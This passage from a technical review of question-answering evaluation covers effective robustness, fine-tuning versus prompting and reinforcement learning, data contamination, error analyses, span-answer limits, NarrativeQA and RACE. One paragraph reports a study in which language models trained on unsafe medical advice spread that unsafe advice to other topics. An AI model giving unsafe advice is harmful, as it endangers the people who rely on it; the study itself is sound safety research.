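and accounts for 98% of the variation. D-Net's in-domain score of 84.1 leads one to expect 72.3 on unseen datasets. It scored 72.5, so its effective robustness is only 0.2 points. Delphi's is 0.8. The adversarial entry scored 0.5 points less than expected, because its small gain on unseen datasets came with an equal gain on the training datasets. No system is more than 1.5 points away from the line. The winner's lead of 10.7 points is therefore almost entirely what one would expect of a better reader, with hardly any extra resistance to unfamiliar data.

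Awadalla and colleagues applied this measure to more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the only in-domain dataset. Their 15 other datasets were Miller and colleagues' four new sets and eleven from the competition. They fitted the line to the models that had been fully fine-tuned on SQuAD to select spans. They converted the scores to a logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range near 100% much as the probit scale does. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20.

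Most of the training choices they examined changed performance on unseen datasets only as much as the change in performance on the training dataset would predict. Models that read the whole text at once, such as BERT, were no more robust than models that generate text word by word, such as GPT-2, when both learned to select answer spans from the text. Size was not strongly related to effective robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model's weights or adds a few new ones, made no noticeable difference, and neither did RXF and FreeLB, which add small disturbances during training to make models more robust.

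These findings mean that you can roughly predict how a model will do on other datasets from its SQuAD score. A model with a higher SQuAD score still gets more answers right on unseen data, so bigger or better models are still useful.

The exceptions were models that had not been fine-tuned, which were well above the line. Some were zero-shot models, prompted with only the passage and question, and others used in-context learning, which added a few solved examples to the prompt. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two had similar averages on the other 15 datasets.

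Fine-tuning gradually removed this advantage. For GPT models fine-tuned to write out the answer, going from 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples improved the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. With only a few examples, models that still generated text kept some of their effective robustness, while those given a new span-selecting layer had about the same effective robustness as fully fine-tuned models.

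The robustness measure doesn't quite show that prompted models read unfamiliar text better. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model many things that are useful only there, such as whether annotators usually include a person's title in the answer. This raises the model's SQuAD score, and with it the score expected on other datasets. A prompted model lacks this advantage, so it can appear more robust without answering any more questions correctly on those datasets. On new kinds of documents, the best in-context model and the best fine-tuned model of 2022 were about equally good.

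Some datasets departed from the average. On SearchQA, the only zero-shot or in-context models with an advantage were the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B, and better SQuAD scores brought less improvement than on other datasets. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved slowly as their SQuAD scores rose to about 70, and quickly after that. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that the architectures they compared were pre-trained on different text, and that a source dataset other than SQuAD might give different results.

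*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar regularity in newer models, though for a very different behaviour. Five language models learned to give unsafe medical advice from examples. The rate at which they then gave unsafe advice on do-it-yourself questions closely tracked their rate on medical questions, and a single line fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the regularisation mostly moved models along that line. Updating only the last three layers made the line flatter, so less of the behaviour spread. Whether the same restriction would change how well reading skills transfer is a separate question, and there the aim would be a steeper line.

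### Fine-tuning language models in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning a small language model still helps a lot on the tasks it was trained for, and much less on others. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) trained models of one to two billion parameters on 14 medical tasks in Italian, then tested them on six datasets held out of training. The tasks include answering multiple-choice questions and marking medical terms in clinical notes, so the test is broader than span selection. The prompted models were given four solved examples.

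| Average score | Trained tasks | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 54.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 36.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 63.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, prompted | 17.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B, prompted | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B, fine-tuned | 59.4 | 31.4 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scores 9 points higher than a model almost twenty times its size on the trained tasks, but 22 points lower on the unseen datasets. Fine-tuning improved all the small models on the unseen datasets too, but only by between a tenth and just over a quarter as much as on the trained tasks. Three of the six unseen datasets are medical exams, where a larger model's greater knowledge surely helps, so the 22-point gap reflects size as well as training.

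Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on a new dataset that calls for a different kind of answer. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 450,000 general questions, each with five retrieved documents. They improved on general-knowledge and web-search datasets but became worse on datasets with long answers and on those classed as "context-critical". On biomedical questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama improved and larger models stayed about the same.

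*Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) gives a clearer view of how this happens. Its models write questions about a document, and the answers fill in the details of an event, such as who took part. After fine-tuning, F1 on 500 examples from each of three unseen datasets changed as follows for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3:

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
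|---|---|---|
| DocEE (long documents with many details) | 46.5 | 55.3 |
| MUC4 (news) | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| GENEVA (short, simple texts) | 59.1 | 52.8 |

The fine-tuned model wrote more targeted questions than the original model, which made its extractions more precise but caused it to miss more details. The targeted questions helped on one unseen dataset and hurt on another, a difference that a single average would hide. On DocEE, the gain in precision more than made up for a drop in recall from 82.9 to 63.6. On GENEVA, the original model's broader questions worked better because the dataset accepts several mentions of the same thing for each detail.

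Fine-tuning remains hard to beat when the test resembles the training data. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) asked models to compare two accounts of an event and extract the statements that agree, that conflict, or that appear in only one account. Fine-tuning raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 15 to 28 points, and it overtook the prompted Qwen3.6-35B on some of the tasks. However, other language models had produced most of the reference answers, so the fine-tuned model may have partly learned how those models choose statements. The test examples also came from the same collection as the training data, so the results don't show how much of the gain would carry over to another collection.

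### Does reinforcement learning preserve more breadth?

The fine-tuning described so far is supervised, which trains the model to reproduce reference answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Reinforcement learning might preserve more breadth, since Gupta and colleagues traced some of the damage from fine-tuning to reference answers worded differently from the model's own.

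*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example in question answering, trained language models to reason, send a query to a search engine, read the results and repeat this until they could answer. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. The training loss covers the model's own words and queries but not the retrieved text, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

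The models were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on those two and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Across all seven, a 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 41% higher than the baselines that retrieve passages, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 20% higher. *ReSearch* (2025) uses the same approach with a single training dataset and also reports that the skill carries over to several others.

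These averages probably overstate how far the skill extends. Two of the seven datasets are in-domain. The other five also have short factual answers, and three of them consist of multi-hop questions like HotpotQA's. A model rewarded for exact matches will learn to answer in a few words, which raises its score on every dataset of this kind. Good results on these datasets don't show whether the model could summarise a document or handle an answer that depends on conditions.

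Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reviews several experiments in which it did, including one on medical multiple-choice questions where reinforcement learning scored 8 points higher on out-of-domain data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that these experiments differ widely in their conditions. Some gave the supervised model no worked reasoning to learn from, and others trained it only briefly. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it gained new ones that transfer. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), supervised fine-tuning can match or exceed reinforcement learning if the training data are suitable.

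Reinforcement learning often raises in-domain scores too, which also complicates the comparison. *Stop Thinking, Start Looking* (2026), which deals with questions about images of financial documents, reports an in-domain F1 of 0.718 for reinforcement learning and 0.668 for supervised fine-tuning. If a better in-domain score usually brings a better out-of-domain one, as it did in 2019 and 2022, a higher out-of-domain score is not evidence of greater robustness. Testing for robustness would require comparing the two methods at equal in-domain scores.

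### Prompted models on a new extractive dataset

Language models can now do well on extractive questions without fine-tuning on the dataset, as the scores of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 on SQuAD showed. However, SQuAD has been public since 2016, so the models may have seen it in training. The newer *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) contains 1.2 million questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Every answer appears word for word in its article. Gemini then reworded each question without seeing the article, to make word matching less effective.

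Smart compared two kinds of model in the 261 languages with enough data. Language models received two solved examples in the prompt. Encoders, which are BERT-like models that select spans of text, had a training set in each language.

| Model | Parameters | Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 Instruct | 24 billion | Two examples | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | Two examples | 52.4 |
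| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Two examples | 47.3 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.56 billion | Fine-tuned | 23.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.56 billion | Fine-tuned | 20.2 |

The prompted models scored about twice as high, although only the encoders had trained on the dataset. This reverses the usual advantage of in-domain training, but other factors may have contributed. The prompted models are at least 14 times larger, and the encoders' training sets could be as small as 1,024 examples, compared with more than 80,000 for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD. The passages are also whole articles, which an encoder often has to read in pieces. Scores are lower than on SQuAD, largely because the average includes many languages with little text online. None of the models is close to the best available in 2026, so the figures don't show how well the best prompted models can do.

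### When the test may be in the training data

For the models of 2019, "out-of-domain" had a clear meaning, since a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD had never seen a NewsQA question. The datasets used since then have mostly been on the web for years, and language models learn from enormous collections of web text. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that general tests of robustness therefore face data leakage, usually called contamination.

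A contaminated model may have seen a dataset's passages alone, its questions with their answers, or its training examples, which developers sometimes include deliberately. Seeing only the passages is the mildest form, and it predates large language models. BERT's pre-training text included English Wikipedia, and therefore probably many of SQuAD's paragraphs. This helps somewhat, but it doesn't show the model which question an annotator will ask or which words count as the answer. A model that has seen the questions and answers may be able to answer without reading the passage.

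This also complicates effective robustness, which assumes that a model was trained on one dataset and not the others. If a language model's pre-training data included all 16 datasets in Awadalla and colleagues' comparison, its scores will be similar across them and it will look robust. If the data included SQuAD more often than the rest, which is plausible because SQuAD is the most popular, the model will look less robust than it is. Correcting for either effect requires access to the pre-training data.

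Two kinds of evidence avoid most of the contamination problem. One is questions written after a model's training data were collected. *MultiWikiQA* comes close, although its passages are from a 2023 copy of Wikipedia that may well have been in the models' training data. The other is a comparison of the same model before and after fine-tuning, as in Ferrazzi and colleagues' study. Both versions have the same pre-training data, so contamination can raise both scores but is unlikely to explain why fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 27 points on the trained tasks and only 6 on the unseen datasets.

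## Reading the wrong answers of one question-answering system

Average scores don't show which kinds of question a model gets wrong, so researchers usually have to read its answers to find out. Zhou, Liu and Dong (2022) did this for a small extractive model in *Build a Robust QA System with Transformer-based Mixture of Experts*. The model answered factual questions well but failed on questions that asked for a summary of a passage or set several conditions at once. The researchers attributed some of these failures to a lack of similar questions in the training data.

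### Training data and scores

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on 50,000 examples each from SQuAD, NewsQA and Natural Questions, and tested it on RACE, DuoRC and RelationExtraction. They also trained most versions of the model on 127 examples from each of the last three datasets. The Stanford course handout *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022) describes the same data split, with 382 out-of-domain validation questions for comparing versions of a model and 4,360 for the final test.

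| Model | F1 on the validation questions |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions only | 39.81 |
| SQuAD only | 42.13 |
| NewsQA only | 43.47 |
| One expert per source dataset | 47.10 |
| All three source datasets | 48.83 |
| All three and the 381 target examples | 51.33 |
| The same data, sparsely gated mixture of experts | 51.90 |
| The same data, Switch Transformer | 52.05 |
| Switch Transformer with augmented target examples | 53.48 |

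Most of the improvement came from the data. Training on all three sources gave 5.4 points more than training on the best single source, though it also tripled the number of examples. The 381 target examples added 2.5 points while making up only 0.25% of the training set. The new architecture and the augmentation together added 2.1 points, which could be partly chance, because an average over 382 questions has a standard error of roughly two points.

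The final test scores are 59.5 F1 and 41.7 exact match in the paper's abstract and conclusion, but 59.3 and 42.0 in its results. Both F1 figures are well above the validation score, probably because the test has an easier mix of questions. RelationExtraction makes up 62% of the test questions but only a third of the validation questions, and even the 2019 baseline answered its template questions well.

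### Experts and gates

A mixture of experts contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much weight each expert gets for a particular input. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for input x, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight from the gate, the combined output is

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

Suppose two experts score a word 2 and 4 as the start of the answer, and the gate weights these scores 0.7 and 0.3. The combined score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. Ideally, the experts specialise in different kinds of text or question, and the gate combines their scores in a useful way when the text or question is unfamiliar.

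The course handout suggests using a separate DistilBERT for each dataset, and Zhou and colleagues tried this. They fine-tuned one model on each of the three source datasets, then used the 381 target examples to train a gate that combined the models' outputs. This scored 47.10, better than any of the three models alone but worse than the 48.83 of a single model trained on all the source data and no target examples. They call this a mixture of "non-experts". The gate could only blend the three models' outputs, and none of those models did well on the target datasets.

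In the two more successful designs, the gate and the experts were trained together on all six datasets. The sparsely gated version adds the experts after DistilBERT's last layer. The Switch Transformer puts them inside DistilBERT, where the gate sends each token to a single expert.

But the highest score in the table came from a Switch Transformer with only one expert, so the system's small advantage over ordinary DistilBERT can't come from specialisation among experts. Adding experts generally didn't help. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the gate sends most inputs to a few experts that happen to do well early on, so these get most of the training and the rest contribute noise. A stronger penalty for uneven use of the experts raised the 16-expert version's score from 50.4 to 51.3, still below that of the single-expert version.

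*QAGAN* (Shrivastava and Wang, 2022) used the same data split and pre-trained model but applied a version of the adversarial training that Lee and colleagues tried in 2019. Its best test score was 58.9 F1, within a point of Zhou and colleagues' result.

### Altered copies of the target examples

Data augmentation creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. Zhou and colleagues applied it only to the 381 target examples, since the source datasets were already large. One technique makes four altered copies of each passage by replacing some words with synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping words and deleting words. It doesn't change any word that also occurs in the answer. The other technique translates the text before and after the answer into Spanish, French or German and back into English, which rephrases the passage but preserves the answer.

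With the Switch Transformer, altering words added 0.3 points, back-translation added 0.9, and the two together added 1.4. Back-translation lowered out-of-domain scores in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, but they paraphrased the source data, while Zhou and colleagues paraphrased scarce examples from the datasets they were testing on. For a DistilBERT trained only on the 381 examples, the two techniques together raised F1 from 26.0 to 30.6.

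### Which questions failed

Zhou and colleagues found the system especially good at factual questions with a single answer stated in the passage. It correctly answered that new Facebook users need an "email address", that Boris Diaw's team is the "San Antonio Spurs" and that Hasumi received his MBA from "Harvard University".

The next table lists the mismatches they printed. The first six F1 scores follow from the standard scoring rules, and Zhou and colleagues reported the last two.

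| Question | System's answer | Reference answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do we know about California sea lions? | are the fastest of all the | Males are much larger than females | 20 |
| What does Dong-Jin do to Ryu? | ambushes and murders the organ dealers | set up an electric booby trap on his doorknob, which renders Ryu unconscious | 0 |
| Where can you enjoy both convenient transport and beautiful beaches? | Thailand has a lot to offer, from the party-central Bangkok | Melbourne, Australia | 0 |
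| What year did Santer-Poos Ministry II start? | 1989 and 13 July 1994 | 1989 | 33 |
| Why do Ryu and Dong Jin wait at each others' residence? | attempt to kill | Ryu arrives at Dong-jin's residence in an attempt to kill him | 46 |
| What is Constans's brothers name? | Constantine II and Constantius II | Constantius II | 57 |
| In which stage will people feel most uncomfortable? | third stage | withdrawal stage | 50 |
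| According to the news report, what does Beijing have in common with Los Angeles? | gray haze | smog | 0 |

The sea-lion answer is not even a complete phrase. Zhou and colleagues think the model was probably continuing from the words "California sea lions" in the passage. A span-selecting model can easily produce such a fragment, because nothing in the procedure requires the words between the start and the end to form a complete phrase. The answer still earns 20 points of F1 because it shares the word "are" with the reference. (The passage may also support other answers, which would make the reference a poor guide.)

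The Dong-Jin answer describes a violent act, but the victims are the organ dealers, not Ryu. The correct answer may also have been too long for the system to return. The baseline code in the course handout returns at most 15 tokens by default, and the reference answer has 13 words and a comma, or 14 tokens before the model splits any rare words into pieces. If Zhou and colleagues kept that setting, the system may have been unable to select the full answer, whatever it had learned.

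The beaches question asks for a place that meets two conditions. The system selected part of a sentence about Thailand. Thailand is the wrong place, and the selected text isn't a place name. Without the passage, we can't tell whether Thailand met one of the conditions or merely appeared in a sentence that looked relevant.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures on the sea-lion and Dong-Jin questions to too little training on questions of the form "What do we know about X?" and "What does A do to B?", because they found very few of these in the in-domain training examples. They say the model fails on questions with several conditions because it has not yet learned to reason over a long paragraph, but they don't say whether such questions were also rare in the training examples.

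The paper's explanation of the Constans error is probably wrong. It suggests that the missing apostrophe and the plural "brothers" led the model to return two similar names. But the Roman emperor Constans did have two brothers, Constantine II and Constantius II, so the model's answer is more complete than the reference answer.

### Right answers marked wrong

Zhou and colleagues argue that "third stage" and "gray haze" deserve full credit because, in the passages, they refer to the same things as the reference answers. Shrivastava and Wang give similar examples. Their system answered "music industry" where the reference was "music", and placed Tesla's laboratory at "89 Liberty Street in Manhattan" where the reference was "Manhattan".

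Such cases are common enough to distort the scores. For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers to SQuAD questions. Raters judged whether a model's answer was equivalent to a reference answer it did not match exactly, meaning that it left out nothing important and added nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. They judged 55% of the pairs equivalent.

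F1 depends heavily on the number of reference answers. SQuAD's development questions have about three on average. When Bulian and colleagues kept only one, XLNet's F1 fell from 94.2 to 86.6, though human raters judged 96.7% of its answers correct. BiDAF's F1 with one reference was 73.3, while raters judged 83.3% of its answers correct. Single-reference F1 therefore understated both models' accuracy by about 10 points. The examples Zhou and colleagues discuss have only one reference each, so their system's score may be too low by a similar amount, though Bulian and colleagues tested different models on a different dataset.

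F1 can also be too high for a wrong answer. One SQuAD question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between two classes of computational problems, NP and co-NP. The answer "P is not equal to NP" scores 84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", although it makes a different claim.

Language models that write their answers make the problem worse. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested eight open models on four datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP, and had people judge 1,288 of the answers. Exact match scores correlated with those judgements at only 0.22 and F1 scores at 0.40, while judgements by Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters correlated at 0.85. For example, "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" gets little credit from F1 when the reference is "2", but both the people and Qwen accepted it.

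The scoring method can reverse one's view of a model. On DROP, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 34.2 exact match and 50.8 F1, but its score rose to 83.3 when the Qwen judge assessed the answers that didn't match exactly. Automatic judges are less reliable when answers contain several items. On questions about people's jobs, the correlation with human judgement was only 0.35. The judge once accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician".

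Reference answers can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues started with 200 questions for human checking and discarded 39 because the reference answer was incorrect.

### How far a few examples can go

Zhou and colleagues printed eight answers that did not match the reference and did not say how they chose them. If the system's exact-match score on the 382 validation questions was close to its 42% on the test set, more than 200 answers did not match. The examples show that the system fails on some summary and multi-condition questions, but not how common these failures are.

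Even larger hand-read samples can mislead. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers with error analyses and found that they examined between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. They also asked ten people who had built reading-comprehension models to reproduce a published category of BiDAF's errors, "imprecise answer boundaries". The participants were confident that they had captured it, but their versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. "Questions that ask for a summary" is an even looser category. The Dong-Jin question arguably asks about one event in a plot, and Zhou and colleagues group it with the sea-lion question mainly because both forms of question were rare in training.

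Reading only the errors creates another problem, because a feature common among wrong answers may be just as common among right ones. Wu and colleagues found 192 SQuAD questions on which BiDAF chose the wrong name, date or other item of the right type. These errors alone are weak evidence that similar items in a passage cause mistakes, because BiDAF was right on 79% of all questions whose passages contained other items of the same type as the answer, compared with 80% of all questions with a name, date or similar item as the answer. When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen item in the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol, BiDAF found the correct answer in only 48% of them.

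Zhou and colleagues don't report how many summary questions the system answered correctly or how many the training data contained. They mention looking only through the in-domain examples, although the system had also trained on 127 RACE questions and altered copies of them. Their explanation is plausible, particularly since SQuAD's instructions discouraged questions with long answers, but it is still a hypothesis about two examples.

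### An earlier error analysis of news questions

*Machine Comprehension Based on Learning to Rank* (Tian and Li, 2016) had already reported summarisation as a cause of failure on questions about CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each question is a sentence from the article's summary with one name removed, and the system must choose the missing name from those in the article. Numbered markers replace all the names to prevent systems from using outside knowledge about the people. Tian and Li's system ranked the candidates using features such as how well the words around them matched the question, and got 65.8% of the CNN test questions right.

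Tian and Li wrote that many of the questions the system failed required summarisation, event detection, or background knowledge and inference. They gave one example of each but no counts. Their summarisation example leaves a blank for the place where a footballer collapsed "within 10 minutes of kickoff". The article never uses those words, but it mentions a goal in the seventh minute and the player leaving the pitch after about five minutes of treatment.

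Here the question condenses the article and the answer is a single name, whereas the sea-lion answer has to condense or select from the passage. A lack of similar training questions also can't explain the error, because all the training questions came from summary sentences.

The event-detection example is closer to a question with several conditions. The article describes two collapses, three years apart, and the question is who collapsed in the earlier one. A system that matches "collapsed" without checking the date can easily choose a name from the wrong one.

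In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) sorted 100 randomly chosen CNN questions into categories by hand and counted how many their neural model answered correctly in each category.

| Type of question | Number | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Same words around the answer | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
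| Partial clues, such as some shared words | 19 | 17 |
| Several sentences needed | 2 | 1 |
| Faulty, because the name markers are wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

The model made 26 errors, and 21 of them were on questions that were faulty, ambiguous or too hard for people. Only one was on a question that required reading several sentences. Tian and Li's system was weaker, so it probably made more genuine reading errors, but they also found a faulty question among its mistakes. The question was about a couple welcoming a son, and its reference answer named the baby as one of his own parents.

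## Questions that ask for a summary of a passage

Zhou and colleagues' system answered "What do we know about California sea lions?" with "are the fastest of all the", while the reference answer was "Males are much larger than females". The model may have failed because it could answer only by marking one continuous stretch of the passage, which suits a name or a date better than a summary. The test may also be at fault, because the question appears to come from RACE, whose exam questions had four options until the conversion to span format removed them. Without the options, even a perfect reader might not have picked the reference answer. Both problems lower the score in the same way.

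### Why spans make poor summaries

A summary usually draws on several sentences, but a span can't join words from different places. People run into this limit too. The NewsQA instructions encouraged workers to highlight a single stretch of text, but Trischler and colleagues found that 5.7% of answers had several parts, often the items of a list. They merged the parts when fewer than three words separated them, which resolved 71% of these cases.

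Models also have difficulty with these questions because they score the start and end of a span separately. Suppose a passage contains ten statements about sea lions that answer the question equally well, and the model gives the first word of each a start probability of 0.1 and the last word of each an end probability of 0.1. Each statement then scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but so does each of the 45 spans that run from the start of one statement to the end of a later one. Real scores are never exactly tied, and many systems limit the length of an answer. Still, when many candidates have similar scores, the best start and the best end can easily belong to different statements, which is one way a model can produce a fragment like the sea-lion answer.

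Shared words give a model little help with questions that ask for a summary, because such a question may share only its topic with the passage. Trischler and colleagues tested how well shared words lead to an answer, using a program that picks the sentence with the most words in common with the question and gives rare words more weight. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA questions. Length was not the main reason for the gap, because the program still found 71.0% after they joined SQuAD passages into texts averaging 40 sentences. Summary questions also don't ask for a name, the kind of answer that Trischler and colleagues' neural model found most easily.

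### What the exam's options did

Lai and colleagues give an example of a summary question from RACE. The passage offers tips for eating sensibly during the holidays, and the question is "What is the best title of the passage?" The correct option is "How to avoid weight gain over holidays". One of the wrong options is "How to avoid holiday feasting", but the passage's advice is to enjoy the food in moderation. A student has to compare only the four titles given, although dozens would be acceptable if the question had no options.

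The MRQA conversion would discard this question because the title doesn't occur word for word in the passage. It keeps a question like the one about sea lions if the passage contains the correct option. It therefore tends to remove questions whose answers summarize the passage and keep those whose answers are one true statement among many. Fisch and colleagues knew that removing the options could make questions ambiguous and checked random examples by hand, but their automatic filter removed only questions that refer to the options.

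The effect on scores can be large. If ten spans answer a question equally well and the dataset lists only one as the reference, a perfect reader who has to guess which one the examiner chose would average 10 out of 100 on exact match. Given the original options, the same reader would score 100, as long as the other three options are false. Three independently chosen references would raise the chance of a match to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, but a converted exam question has only one.

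If a share s of the questions in a test have k equally good answers each, and the rest have one, a perfect reader can expect

exact match = 100 × (1 − s + s/k)

If a tenth of the questions each had ten equally good answers, and only one of the ten was accepted, a perfect reader would score 91 on average. No system in the 2019 competition reached an F1 of 54 on RACE. For ambiguity alone to lower a perfect reader's score to 54, about half of the questions would need ten equally good answers, and more than half if partly matching answers earn partial credit, as they do under F1.

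That seems too many. In *EMBRACE* (2023), Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye examined RACE's high-school test questions and rated the difficulty of 1,181 of them. Questions about a theme, including the main idea or purpose of a text, made up just over a tenth. A similarly sized category, for assertions, may include questions like the one about sea lions. Ambiguity probably lowered the 2019 systems' scores on RACE somewhat, but most of the shortfall came from the systems' own mistakes.

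RACE also had faulty questions before anyone converted it. Lai and colleagues judged 94.5% of a sample to be unambiguous and have a correct answer, and used this figure as the ceiling for human performance. Later checks were less favourable. For *STARC* (2020), readers saw the passage, question and all four options, and indicated whether one, several or none was correct. Zyrianova and colleagues report that those readers all agreed that 18% of the RACE questions had no single correct answer. In their own audit, Zyrianova and colleagues found that 283 of 3,424 questions had options that overlapped in meaning.

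*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes a stricter filter for language-model training data that could remove many of the ambiguous questions. A language model rejects any question that depends on comparing the options, including those that ask what "best describes" something. This makes the remaining questions fairer, but it also removes nearly all the questions about a whole passage. A test of summarising therefore has to either keep the options or let the model write its answer.

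### Early tests of combining sentences

Before 2018, the closest thing to a summarising score was a model's score on questions that need several sentences. Trischler and colleagues labelled a set of questions by hand and found that 20.7% of those from NewsQA and 11.9% of those from SQuAD needed synthesis, their term for combining information from separate sentences. Their model did worse on NewsQA than on SQuAD in every category, with the smallest gap on word matching and the largest on synthesis. They suspected that the relevant sentences are further apart in long news stories.

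Synthesis differs from summarising. One example question for synthesis asks where Brittanee Drexel is from. One sentence in the passage mentions the mother of a 17-year-old from Rochester, New York, and the next makes clear that the girl is Brittanee. A reader has to connect the two sentences, but the answer is still a place name, which a span model can mark.

RACE contains summary questions, but Lai and colleagues reported accuracy only for broader categories of reasoning. A simple word-matching program did better on questions that can be answered by matching words than on those that need reasoning, but a neural model did about equally well on both. Lai and colleagues suggest that the neural model was trained on more reasoning questions than matching questions, and that it represents the options of easy questions, such as four colours, with similar vectors, which makes them hard to tell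 apart. The two neural models they tested answered only 43% and 44% of all questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so they may have been too weak for the type of question to matter much.

### NarrativeQA

In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tried to create questions that no single sentence answers. They collected nearly 1,600 books and film scripts and matched each with a plot summary from Wikipedia. Crowd workers saw only the summary and wrote questions as if to test students who had read the whole story. The workers answered in their own words, on a website that prevented copying. The dataset has 46,765 questions, each with two reference answers.

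Models can answer the questions from either the summary (about 650 tokens) or the full story (about 60,000). One question about *Ghostbusters II* is "How is Oscar related to Dana?" The summary states that Dana has had a son, Oscar. The script shows this indirectly, in a scene where a man makes faces at a baby in a buggy and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there, Ms. Barrett." Other questions require combining passages that are far apart. In *Jacob's Ladder*, the hero receives a bayonet wound early in the script, but it isn't clear until the end that the wound killed him.

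Only 44% of the answers occur word for word in the summaries, and 30% in the stories, so Kočiský and colleagues couldn't rely on exact match. One of their measures was ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 based on the length of the longest series of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps.

| ROUGE-L on the test questions | With the summary | With the full story |
|---|---|---|
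| Model that sees only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Model that copies words one at a time | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Span model (simplified BiDAF) | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Span closest to the reference answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| Human answer written from the summary | 57.0 | – |

The fourth row comes from a program that looks up the reference answer and finds the most similar span of the same length. Its score is what a span model could get if it always chose correctly. With the summary, the best span scores about as well as a human answer, though the comparison slightly favours the program because it had two references to match and each human answer had only one. By this measure, the model lost 24 points by choosing the wrong spans and very little by being limited to spans.

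Much of this is because the answers are short, averaging under five tokens. In a sample of 300 questions, 31% asked for a person. Like the CNN questions that Tian and Li studied, many NarrativeQA questions condense a long text but have a brief answer. The best span would surely do much worse on a question that calls for a paragraph.

When answers had to come from the full story, the span model scored lower than a model that was given no story. The span model couldn't process a whole book, so a search program first picked out 200-word chunks that resembled the question. Kočiský and colleagues suspect that the search failed because questions written from a summary share so few words with the story. Saha and colleagues' DuoRC, whose questions are also written from one text and answered from another, poses the same difficulty.

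The model that copied words one at a time could combine words from different places, yet when given the summary it scored 14 points lower than the span model. Being able to build an answer was therefore not enough to do better in 2017. It became useful with large language models, which can write a fluent answer that the text doesn't contain. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tests their written answers on NarrativeQA using only the summaries, while *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021) uses only the full stories. A NarrativeQA score therefore means little unless the reader knows which text the model was given.

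### Choosing from a list in 2026

Language models can also be tested on RACE with its options restored, and the best now score almost perfectly. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on RACE and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand.

A model can score well on multiple-choice questions partly by eliminating bad options. To measure this effect, Eltahir and colleagues took four RACE questions about the same passage, put all sixteen options in one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. For QuALITY, they pooled five questions and twenty options. If a model can identify the right answer, its score should not drop unless an option from another question is also correct. They used other models to check for such options.

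| Accuracy (%) | RACE, four options | RACE, pooled | QuALITY, four options | QuALITY, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3 | 92.9 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
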